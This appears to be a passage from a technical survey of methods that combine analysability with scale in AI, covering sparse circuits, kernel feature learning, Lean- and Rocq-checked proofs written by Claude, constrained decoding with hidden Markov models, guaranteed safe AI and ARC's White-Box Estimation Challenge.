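- **Wrong generalisation.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun matches the first name, but it is also the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori pruned on sentences where both rules work, then tested sentences with two names of the same gender. The full model got 81% of these right, while many of the circuits followed the second rule and got them wrong.

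Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. The experiment also differed from the original in one important way, by setting discarded nodes to zero instead of their averages. Drori made this change because it gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful, though it would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

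One commenter on the post had usually found the opposite, that zeros gave larger circuits, but thought the post demonstrated the changed roles very clearly. Another, who had seen the same problem elsewhere, suggested that a method that removes many nodes at once can choose removals whose effects cancel to produce the right answer. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to switch off, to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that depends on lucky cancellations would fail this test.

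Gao and colleagues had already written that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard of faithfulness, under which an irrelevant node could take any value it normally has without affecting the task. They did check that deleting a circuit from the full model ruins the model's performance on the task, and the bracket circuit predicted a real failure. So at least some of their circuits capture something the model does. The factor of 16 is less certain because it comes from the pruning method that Drori criticised.

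### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning. They set a single weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read these passages and wrote up to 100 short programs to predict where the weight matters. For one weight, the best program checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

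A description passes if switching the weight on only in the predicted places undoes at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and switching it on only in the other places undoes at most 25%. The predicted places must also cover no more than half of the text. The last column of the table counts only weights whose descriptions passed reliably across ten further samples of unseen text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | Unseen text | Reliably, on ten unseen samples |
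|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to non-zero weights in the feedforward layers. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. Most of the dense models' apparent successes disappeared under the strict test.

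Even in the best case, 85% of the non-zero weights have no reliable description. Some of them may have a simple role that the programs couldn't express, since most programs use only a word and its neighbours. The rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

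### Splitting the weights of a dense model

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a finished dense model, which avoids most of the training cost. They approximate each weight matrix $W$ by a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

$$W \approx AB.$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Finding the best $A$ and $B$ of this kind is NP-hard, so the method alternates between improving $A$ and improving $B$. It aims for accuracy on the inputs the matrix receives when the model processes ordinary text.

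A few thousand tokens of text were enough to closely match one matrix of GPT-2, while competing methods needed about a million and produced circuits with more connections. This held for single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters. Errors add up across layers when all the matrices are replaced, and Yan and colleagues did this only in the smallest GPT-2. The replacement had 26.8 million non-zero weights and a loss of 3.90. Adjusting these weights on more text lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model trained from scratch.

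The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens and the sparse model used 2.9 billion, but this excludes the text GPT-2 was trained on. The adjustment also changes the model, so the circuits describe the adjusted model better than they describe GPT-2. Yan and colleagues ranked units by their estimated effect on a task instead of searching for a combination with low loss, which should make chance cancellations less likely.

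Dense models may also be less tangled than this work assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a set of features as the ones sparse autoencoders produce. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks trained to split a model's activity into parts that are rarely active.

### Layers derived from a compression objective

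CRATE, introduced in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), constrains the form of the layers instead of the number of connections. Its design starts from sparse rate reduction, a mathematical measure of how good a representation is. The measure is high when the token vectors form a few compact, distinct groups and most of their entries are zero. Each layer performs one round of an algorithm for increasing this measure. The first half of the round moves tokens towards their groups and closely resembles attention. The second half makes the entries sparser and replaces the usual feedforward layer.

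Because the form of each layer is derived, we know what every layer is for, which is not true of an ordinary transformer. But training still determines the weights, so we can know that a layer compresses without knowing which groups it has found in the data.

CRATE performed well on ImageNet. Its developers used the simplest possible design and didn't try to match the best engineered transformers, so the result doesn't show how much the constraint reduces performance at equal computation. A longer paper on CRATE connects the method to removing noise from data and derives a matching decoder.

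### Kernels that learn features

Kernel regression has an exact solution, but its measure of similarity is fixed. The recursive feature machine, which *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced, updates this measure between rounds. A common version of the kernel is

$$K_M(x,x') = e^{-\gamma\sqrt{(x-x')^\top M\,(x-x')}},$$

where the matrix $M$ determines how much each direction of the input counts. The first round treats all directions alike and fits a function $f$ by ordinary kernel regression. The method then computes how strongly $f$ responds to each direction, averaged over the $n$ training examples,

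$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top,$$

and repeats the regression with the new $M$.

Suppose the target is $3x_1$ and a second input $x_2$ is irrelevant. If the first fit is perfect, the slope is (3, 0) everywhere, so $M$ has a 9 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The next round then treats two inputs that differ only in $x_2$ as identical. Real first fits are imperfect, but *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that when a target depends on only a few directions, even a fit that captures mainly the simplest part of the target can reveal all of those directions. Fixed kernels need far more examples than neural networks to learn this kind of target.

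Recursive feature machines can also learn tasks that researchers usually study in neural networks, such as arithmetic modulo 61 in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024). But they can perform worse than neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified version to close this gap.

The main weakness of recursive feature machines, as with other kernel methods, is scale. *DANCE* (2026) describes training as generally fast below 70,000 examples. At that size, the table of kernel values takes about 20 gigabytes, at four bytes per value, so these machines can hardly be compared with language models at equal computation. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) instead uses recursive feature machines as probes to find the directions for particular concepts inside a large model.

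### A readable last step

The largest models built for analysis constrain only the end of the computation. In *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary transformer produces its final internal representation $z$, which the model then writes as a sum of a few learned prototypes $p_i$ and a remainder $r$. The scores for the next token are

$$Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i\,Wp_i,$$

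where $W$ is the output layer and $a_i \ge 0$ is the strength of each prototype. Training keeps every prototype close to real passages, so a user can see which kinds of training text contributed to a prediction. Models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters scored at most 2.5 percentage points below matched dense models on average, and some scored higher.

Guide Labs trained a model with 8 billion parameters whose last step adds up contributions from human-readable concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and added a second, unlabelled part to the model for everything these don't cover. In smaller models spanning a thousandfold range of computation, they found that this design performed slightly worse, but the gap didn't grow with scale, and the larger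 models relied more on the concepts. The 8-billion-parameter model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

These constraints reduce capability little, partly because they don't apply to most of the network. For example, we can see exactly how much the concept "medicine" added to a word's score in the last step, but the transformer that computed the concept's relevance is as hard to analyse as any other.

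## Can a system that resists analysis be paired with a part that does not?

Guide Labs put a readable last step on a network that nobody can analyse. Another option is to leave the network alone and check its answers with a separate program. This works where answers are hard to find but easy to check. For a 3-SAT formula, a large model can propose an assignment, and a program of a few lines can test every clause. If all the clauses hold, the assignment is a solution however the model produced it, so we only have to trust the checking program.

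The guarantee covers only the answer. A model may still miss a solution that exists, and no theory predicts how long the search will take.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematical proofs are also easier to check than to find, if every step is explicit. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from a fixed set of rules.

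Suppose we define the addition of whole numbers by two rules, $a + 0 = a$ and $a + (b+1) = (a+b) + 1$, and want to prove that $0 + n = n$ for every $n$. The first rule gives $0 + 0 = 0$. If $0 + n = n$ for some $n$, the second rule gives $0 + (n+1) = (0+n) + 1 = n + 1$, so the statement also holds for the next number. The kernel checks that each rewriting matches a rule and that the two parts form a valid proof by induction, which covers infinitely many numbers in a few steps. A shorter attempt might turn $0 + n$ into $n + 0$ and apply the first rule. The kernel would reject it because neither rule allows the swap, which is correct but needs its own proof.

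In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing such proofs one of the best uses of language models. "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", he writes, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The largest demonstration in mathematics so far concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995 in 129 pages that took months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Readers can trust the result without reading all of this if they check that the theorem and its definitions mean what they should, that the proof relies on no unusual axioms, which Lean can list, and that Lean's kernel works properly. The theorem fits on one line and states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$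 for any $n > 2$.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The same division of labour applies to software, although software is harder to describe than Fermat's equation. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running code on huge numbers of generated inputs.

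Claude turned these tests into theorems. Testing can only show that no input tried so far has crashed the program. The theorem is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes. There are too many such inputs to check one by one (the number has more than 150 million digits), so the proof has to use the structure of the code. For example, if a loop copies its input into a buffer with 100 places and checks before each write that the position is below 100, every write lands inside the buffer, however long the input is.

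The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the results, which come to about 180 million lines of proof according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

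EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the guarantee:

- It covers 239 entry points, not every function in the libraries.
- The programs run in a single thread, so the proofs don't cover errors that depend on the timing of parallel threads.
- The proofs are about compiled code for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux in place of the real one.
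- Claude could not prove every target. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those that remain.

The restriction to RISC-V may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published a week later, reports an end-to-end proof about a compiled Linux program for x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common.

This work is usually compared with the verification of seL4, a small operating system kernel. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anthropic's project took a few weeks, but the seL4 proof established much more. It showed that the kernel matches a detailed description of its behaviour. A proof that a program never crashes is weaker, because even an image decoder that always returned a black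 picture would satisfy it. In one case Claude did prove a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to the published standard for its format.

### Where the difficulty goes

A checker can only compare a program with its specification, so somebody has to get the specification right. Suppose we require a sorting program to return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. We also have to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. This second requirement is easy to forget, and no proof checker will add it.

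Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this work because the existing tests already defined what counts as a failure. Few programs come with a definition of everything they should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling as proofs have become easier to produce. They discuss an experiment in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude translate a software package into Lean and sometimes into TLA+, a language for describing how systems change over time, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct, because its proofs are about a description of the code that may be wrong. Proofs about compiled programs, like those for the 123 libraries, avoid this particular problem.

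Some requirements can't even be stated in the available language. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains that TLA+ describes a system by the sequences of states it can go through. It can easily express that two traffic lights are never green at once. But a login page may need to take equally long to reject every wrong password, so that an attacker learns nothing from the delay. This requirement compares sequences with each other, so we can't state it as a property of individual sequences.

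Even with a correct specification, a proof depends on assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed Lean proofs for SP1, which produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly. The proofs assume that Lean's kernel works and that the developers faithfully transferred the design into Lean and correctly translated the official description of RISC-V. For reasons like these, Keles writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that he does not feel very confident when he hears that a system has been formally verified, although he is optimistic about the method.

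Pairing a large model with a checker keeps the model's scale but gives up some of its generality, because the checker needs a formal definition of a correct output. A chatbot can write an essay or advise a patient, but nobody has a formal definition of a good essay or sound advice.

### Steering a language model with a hidden Markov model

A checker acts only after the large model has produced something, but a tractable model can also intervene at every word. Suppose a text must contain a certain phrase. To choose the next word properly, we need to know, for each candidate, the probability that the finished text will contain the phrase. We can't compute this efficiently with a large language model, because we would have to add up the probabilities of all suitable continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ continuations of 20 tokens.

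Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, get an approximate answer from a hidden Markov model, one of the simpler probabilistic circuits. They train it on text sampled from the language model, so that it imitates that model. Their method, Ctrl-G, then picks each token $x_t$ with a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot p_{\text{HMM}}(\text{constraint met} \mid x_{\le t}),$$

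where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $x_{\le t}$ also includes the new token.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup", two words remain, and "cold" must appear. The language model gives "boils" a probability of 0.7 and "gets" 0.3. In the hidden Markov model, only one state produces "cold", with probability 0.25. After "gets", the chance of being in this state at the next word is 0.8, so "cold" follows with probability $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$. After "boils", the chance is 0.04, so "cold" follows with probability $0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.01$.

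| Next word | Language model | Chance of "cold" afterwards | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boils | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 10% |
| gets | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 90% |

At the last word, every choice except "cold" gets a factor of zero, so the text always meets the constraint, even if the hidden Markov model is a poor imitation of the language model. A poor imitation does make the wording less natural. For example, if the language model's own probability of "cold" after "gets" were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the correct figure for "gets" would be 81%, not 90%.

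For longer texts, Zhang and colleagues write the constraint as a finite automaton, which reads one token at a time and moves between a few states. For the phrase "gets cold", the automaton needs three states: nothing found yet, "gets" just read, and phrase complete. Let $P_t(z,s)$ be the probability of ending in an accepting state when the hidden Markov model is in state $z$ and the automaton in state $s$ after $t$ tokens. Working backwards from the end of the text,

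$$P_t(z,s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_{x} p(x \mid z')\,P_{t+1}(z',\,s_x),$$

where $s_x$ is the automaton's state after it reads $x$. At the end, $P$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for all others. The time grows in proportion to the length of the text and the size of the automaton, and with the square of the number of hidden states.

Simpler tools only block tokens that would make the constraint impossible to meet. In the example, they would leave the probability of "boils" at 70%, since "cold" could still follow, so they would often produce "The soup boils cold". When Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", one such tool attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

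On a test of writing sentences that contain three to five given concepts, Ctrl-G with a version of GPT-2 met the constraint every time. Three methods that don't guarantee this met it between 47% and 98.8% of the time. Ctrl-G's sentences were also closer to human-written ones than those of GeLaTo, an earlier method that uses hidden Markov models in the same way but handles only required keywords. In a story-editing task, human judges preferred a 7-billion-parameter model with Ctrl-G to GPT-4, but this comparison is dated because GPT-4 is now far behind the best models.

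The main limitation is that the constraint has to fit into a small automaton, which is possible for required phrases and length limits but not for truth or politeness. Combining constraints can also multiply the number of states, so five automata with ten states each may need up to 100,000 states together. Hidden Markov models also give only rough estimates of what will follow, because they predict text much less well than transformers.

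### Circuits in diffusion language models

Li, Shao and colleagues instead use a probabilistic circuit to speed up text generation. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, in any order. To keep the calculation manageable, they choose the word for each blank independently. In the sentence "He is from ___ ___", a model might give "San" 60% and "New" 40% for the first blank, and "Diego" 60% and "York" 40% for the second. Independent choices then produce "San York" or "New Diego" 48% of the time. Filling the blanks one at a time avoids this but is slower.

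In *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) multiply the network's probabilities by those of a circuit that has learned which words go together. Suppose the network gives each word of "San Diego" a probability of 0.6 and each word of "New York" 0.4, while the circuit gives each full name 0.5. The products are $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.18$ and $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.08$, and every other combination gets zero. Dividing by their sum of 0.26 gives 69% for San Diego and 31% for New York. Both answers make sense, but the method exaggerates the network's preference for San Diego by counting it once for each blank. With many blanks the sum has an enormous number of terms, but a circuit can compute it exactly in a single pass.

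Training the circuit takes about three hours on one graphics processor and leaves the network unchanged. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, accuracy with 64 generation steps rose from 34.0% to 56.4%. Unlike Ctrl-G, this method provides no guarantees about the text. The exact part makes the output more coherent, but the combined system is as hard to analyse as before.

### Guaranteed safe AI

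In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed using the generator-checker design for AI systems that act in the physical world. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system's behaviour meets the specification if the world model is right.

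For example, suppose a water tank is 10 metres high. Each minute it loses a fifth of its water, and then a neural network adds up to 1 metre. The specification is that the tank never overflows. If the level is now at most 5 metres, it will be at most $0.8 \times 5 + 1 = 5$ metres a minute later. So if the level starts at 5 metres or less, it never rises above 5, whatever the network does. This proof works for a network of any size, because it uses only the limit on the network's output.

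Critics object that nobody can model the physical world well enough. If leaves partly block the drain and the tank loses only 5% of its water each minute, it can overflow within eight minutes, even though the proof contains no mistake. The tank can at least be described by a simple equation, but we have no equations of similar quality for how a person will react to advice or how a new molecule will affect a body. Chips are far more predictable, yet their designers often prove properties only of some parts and test the rest with random inputs.

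One reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. Suppose we assume only that the tank loses between 5% and 20% a minute. The network may then add at most half a metre, since $0.95 \times 10 + 0.5 = 10$. This restores the guarantee but halves what the controller can do, and with enough uncertainty it could do nothing useful. Sensors can also compare the tank with the model and raise an alarm when the two differ, which helps if there is time to shut the system down safely. Supporters add that a proof about a component only has to be done once, since later proofs can build on it. These replies are convincing for engineered systems with known failure modes, but much less so for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

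The British research agency ARIA has funded the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, originally led by Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should only operate behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions. In November 2025 it dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway.

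The programme moved the £18 million for this work to tools for modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

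The critics' objection is weakest for software, because a processor follows its description far more closely than a tank or a patient does. ARIA gives different reasons for the change, mainly that results come faster in software and that the need is urgent. The plan still includes power grids and clinical trials. For systems with neural controllers, it proposes training a second network as a certificate, a function whose properties imply that the system is safe. In the tank example, the number 5 serves as the certificate. But checking a neural certificate means verifying a network, which is hard when the network has many inputs. Ammann also expects trust to depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is developing ways for people to inspect them.

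### Could AI supply the missing theory?

If AI can prove theorems this well, it might also produce the theory of neural networks that people have failed to find. Some open problems are precise enough to give to an AI system. For example, a program can measure whether a new method estimates the accuracy of ARC's 432-parameter network better than sampling does. AI systems have also gone beyond translating known proofs by finding the algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis.

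But that hypothesis, like Fermat's Last Theorem, was a precise statement before any AI worked on it. We have no comparable statement whose proof would explain why large networks work. Simon and colleagues describe the field as shifting from a mathematical study of what is possible to a scientific effort to explain what happens, and they expect its progress to look more like that of a science. Much of the work is choosing which quantities to describe and which simplifications to make, and Lean can't be used to evaluate those choices. For example, a theorem about Gaussian inputs may be correct but irrelevant to text.

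Experiments could do part of the checker's job. An AI system could propose a formula for, say, the exponent of a scaling law and train models to test it. This is a weaker check than a proof because it covers only the cases tested. A system that tries a million formulas will find some that fit by luck, so it would need new models and new data to tell which ones are right.

A successful formula might still not be the theory that Simon and colleagues want, since they ask for insight as well as predictions. They compare a theory that describes everything to a map as large as the world. A correct 13-million-line proof about a network could have the same problem. It would be enough for an engineer who only needs the guarantee, but it wouldn't help a researcher understand why the network works.

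## How is progress on combining analysis and scale measured?

We can plot each method with its ability at a fixed amount of computation on one axis and the strength of what we can prove or calculate about it on the other. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. The methods that no other dominates form the frontier, and the field progresses when a new method moves the frontier outward.

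### An example with four methods

Suppose four image classifiers each take 100 hours to train, and a verifier then determines their certified accuracy for small changes to the images.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% |
| B | 90% | 50% |
| C | 85% | 45% |
| D | 75% | 65% |

Classifier B dominates C because it has higher accuracy and higher certified accuracy. A, B and D form the frontier, so choosing among them means trading accuracy against certified accuracy. A new classifier with 92% accuracy and 55% certified accuracy would dominate B and move the frontier.

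The table leaves out how long the proofs take. Suppose they take almost no time for A, C and D but 900 hours for B. If training and proofs together must fit into 100 hours, B's developers have to use a smaller network that takes 10 hours to train and 90 to verify. If this network reaches only 82% accuracy and 40% certified accuracy, C now dominates B. Comparing the methods under a shared time limit is fairer for a network that developers retrain every week, but proof time hardly matters for one that will run unchanged for years.

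### Six measures in use

Each research area uses its own measure of how strong an analysis is, because there is no common unit. For example, we can't say whether a proof about small changes to an image is stronger or weaker than an accurate forecast of a language model's loss.

| Measure | Held fixed | Scored | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | images, allowed change, time limit | share of images with a correct answer and a proof | failures outside the allowed changes |
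| Tightness of a bound | data, confidence level | gap between guaranteed and measured error | that the guarantee covers a compressed, weaker model |
| Likelihood at equal size | data, number of parameters | loss on new data | differences in computation per parameter |
| Error per operation | networks, budget of operations | error of an estimated average | whether the estimate comes from analysis or sampling |
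| Circuit size at equal loss | loss on ordinary text | connections in the smallest circuit for a task | that the full model may not use the circuit |
| Accuracy of an advance prediction | the prediction, made before the large run | gap between predicted and measured loss | that a fitted curve may do as well as a theory |

The result of a comparison between models can depend on what is held fixed. OpenAI's sparse transformers have much smaller circuits than dense models with the same loss, but they would look far worse compared at equal computation.

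Some of these measures have public competitions, such as VNN-COMP for verification. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on another, in which three teams tested eight methods for locating circuits in language models.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd used error per operation as the measure in a contest that opened in May 2026. Each entrant wrote a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer over normally distributed inputs. AIcrowd compared these estimates with averages over about a billion samples. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic.

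In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a program counted arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gave no advantage. For Phase 1, AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks four times as deep as in the warm-up and an operation budget four times as large. In every round, the budget was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs.

| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Operations per network | Prizes |
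|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 68 billion | none |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 272 billion | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion | $100,000 |

The score combines both axes of the frontier in one number. If an entry uses $C$ operations out of a budget of $B$, then

$$\text{score} = \text{mean squared error} \times \max(0.1,\; C/B),$$

averaged over many networks, and the lowest score wins. AIcrowd originally set the minimum factor at 0.5, to stop extremely cheap but inaccurate estimates from winning, and later lowered it to 0.1.

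With plain sampling, twice as many samples halve the squared error and double the computation, so the score stays the same above the minimum. For any other method, extra computation improves the score only if the error falls by a larger factor than the computation grows. One Phase 1 entrant doubled the number of input points from 20,000 to 40,000, which cut the error by 42% but made the score 15% worse.

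### Sampling won Phase 1

The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). One entrant, skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reported a score 4.2 times better than plain sampling. The entry runs every network on the same 66,048 inputs, which come from an algebraic code. Like ordinary sampling, it uses the weights only to run the network.

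A one-dimensional example shows why fixed points can be more accurate than random ones. For a number $x$ from a standard bell curve, the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ are 0, 1 and 0. The two points −1 and 1 give exactly these averages, while random samples only approximate them. For $x^4$, however, the two points give 1, while the true average is 3. Similarly, the 66,048 points give the exact average of every polynomial up to degree five over directions in 256 dimensions.

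Part of the gain came from better points, which made the squared error about 2.7 times lower than with plain sampling. The rest came from a faster way of multiplying matrices, which reduced the computation to 64% of the budget without changing the answers.

*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* gives a score of about $1.65 \times 10^{-6}$ for the team's mechanistic estimator, which is 2.5 times worse than plain sampling. The team's other entry combined fixed points with a correction calculated from the weights and scored 18 times better than the mechanistic one. However, jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, reports that the mechanistic estimator cut the error by 77% compared with third-order cumulant propagation, another mechanistic method, on the same networks. The leaderboard didn't show this improvement because the estimator still scored worse than sampling.

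When Phase 1 closed, an entry by ednacob led the public leaderboard with a score 35 times better than plain sampling. Organisers had removed two entries with even better (lower) scores, whose accuracy no published technique could explain. ednacob had not published a method by then, so other entrants did not know whether it analyses the networks' weights. Another entrant had proved that, in an idealised model of infinitely wide networks, no fixed set of 66,048 points with positive weights can beat the algebraic set by more than 0.023%. ednacob's error was about five times lower than the algebraic set typically achieves, which suggests a method that adapts to each network.

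Adapting the points could help substantially. The algebraic set consists of 129 groups, and using the true answer to choose a separate weight for each group cut the error about fivefold. But jamesrahenry reports that everything entrants could calculate without the true answer captured only about 1% of the possible gain.

The prizes depend on a separate run with unseen networks, not on the public ranking. This matters because the 50 public networks were unusually easy (the chance of drawing a set that easy was about one in 500), and some entrants had tuned their programs to them.

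### Analysis overtook sampling in Phase 2

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, and this reversed the earlier result. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes a mechanistic estimator that scored about 200 times better than sampling and ranked around tenth on 10 September. It tracks means, covariances, third cumulants and a simplified fourth cumulant through the layers.

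| Phase | Method | Score | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plain sampling | $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 |
| 1 | mechanistic estimator | $1.65 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.4 |
| 1 | fixed points | $1.55 \times 10^{-7}$ | 4.2 |
| 1 | fixed points and a correction from the weights | $9.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 7.1 |
| 1 | public leader, method unpublished | $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 35 |
| 2 | plain sampling | $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 |
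| 2 | ARC's example, means and covariances only | $3.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 |
| 2 | 504aldo's mechanistic estimator | $5.4 \times 10^{-9}$ | 220 |

Most of 504aldo's improvement came from tracking more of the distribution, which made the score about 37 times better than that of ARC's example. Later versions had almost the same error but used half as many operations, which halved the score. The leading entries at that date, whose methods 504aldo didn't know, had slightly lower errors and used about 15% of the budget, compared with 25% for 504aldo's.

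The formula's minimum factor also affects the comparison. ARC's example used only 2.35% of the budget but was scored as if it had used 10%. Without the minimum, it would have beaten sampling by a factor of 13 instead of three. The effect was probably larger in Phase 1, where *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports a score for the example ten times worse than plain sampling's. When jamesrahenry gave a basic analytic method and plain sampling the same number of operations at that size, their results were almost equal.

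An entry's score also depends on how its operations are counted. During Phase 1, AIcrowd began counting each high-precision arithmetic operation as two ordinary ones. According to *Phase 1 write-up*, this raised one mechanistic entry's score from $9.97 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.77 \times 10^{-6}$, although the program and its answers were the same.

### A score for mechanistic estimates

A low score can come from analysis of the weights, well-chosen inputs or arithmetic that takes less compute. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) partly addressed this ambiguity with separate prizes for the best algorithmic idea, $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, which it awards at its discretion. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and careful performance optimisation.

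ARC had also looked for a formal score that would single out mechanistic estimates without human judgement. With $n$ random samples, the squared error is proportional to $1/n$. The sum of these errors over one sample, two samples, three samples and so on, $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$, grows without limit. If the error falls as $1/n^2$ instead, the sum is about 1.64, and even a slightly faster fall than $1/n$ can keep it finite. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator with a finite sum always exists. If so, researchers could have told AI systems to search for such estimators, and might have found mechanistic ones that way.

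The conjecture turned out to be false. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, describe a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model and checked in Lean. They had found mechanistic estimators with finite totals for several problems, such as estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, but not every problem has one. A finite total also doesn't show that an estimator is mechanistic, since quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random samples with evenly spread points, often have finite totals but are not mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues still find the property useful as a rough guide for AI systems, but no longer treat the question as a priority.

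### Tasks, baselines and toy networks

The two phases of ARC's contest show how much the result of a comparison can depend on the task. In jamesrahenry's comparison of basic methods, sampling overtook analysis at about 24 layers for networks 64 neurons wide, but only beyond 48 layers for networks 1,024 neurons wide. Organisers can therefore largely decide which approach wins by choosing the width and depth. A task that suits a new tool helps researchers develop it, as Phase 2 did, but winning on that task is weak evidence that the tool is better in general. VNN-COMP has a similar weakness, since its participants propose many of the benchmarks.

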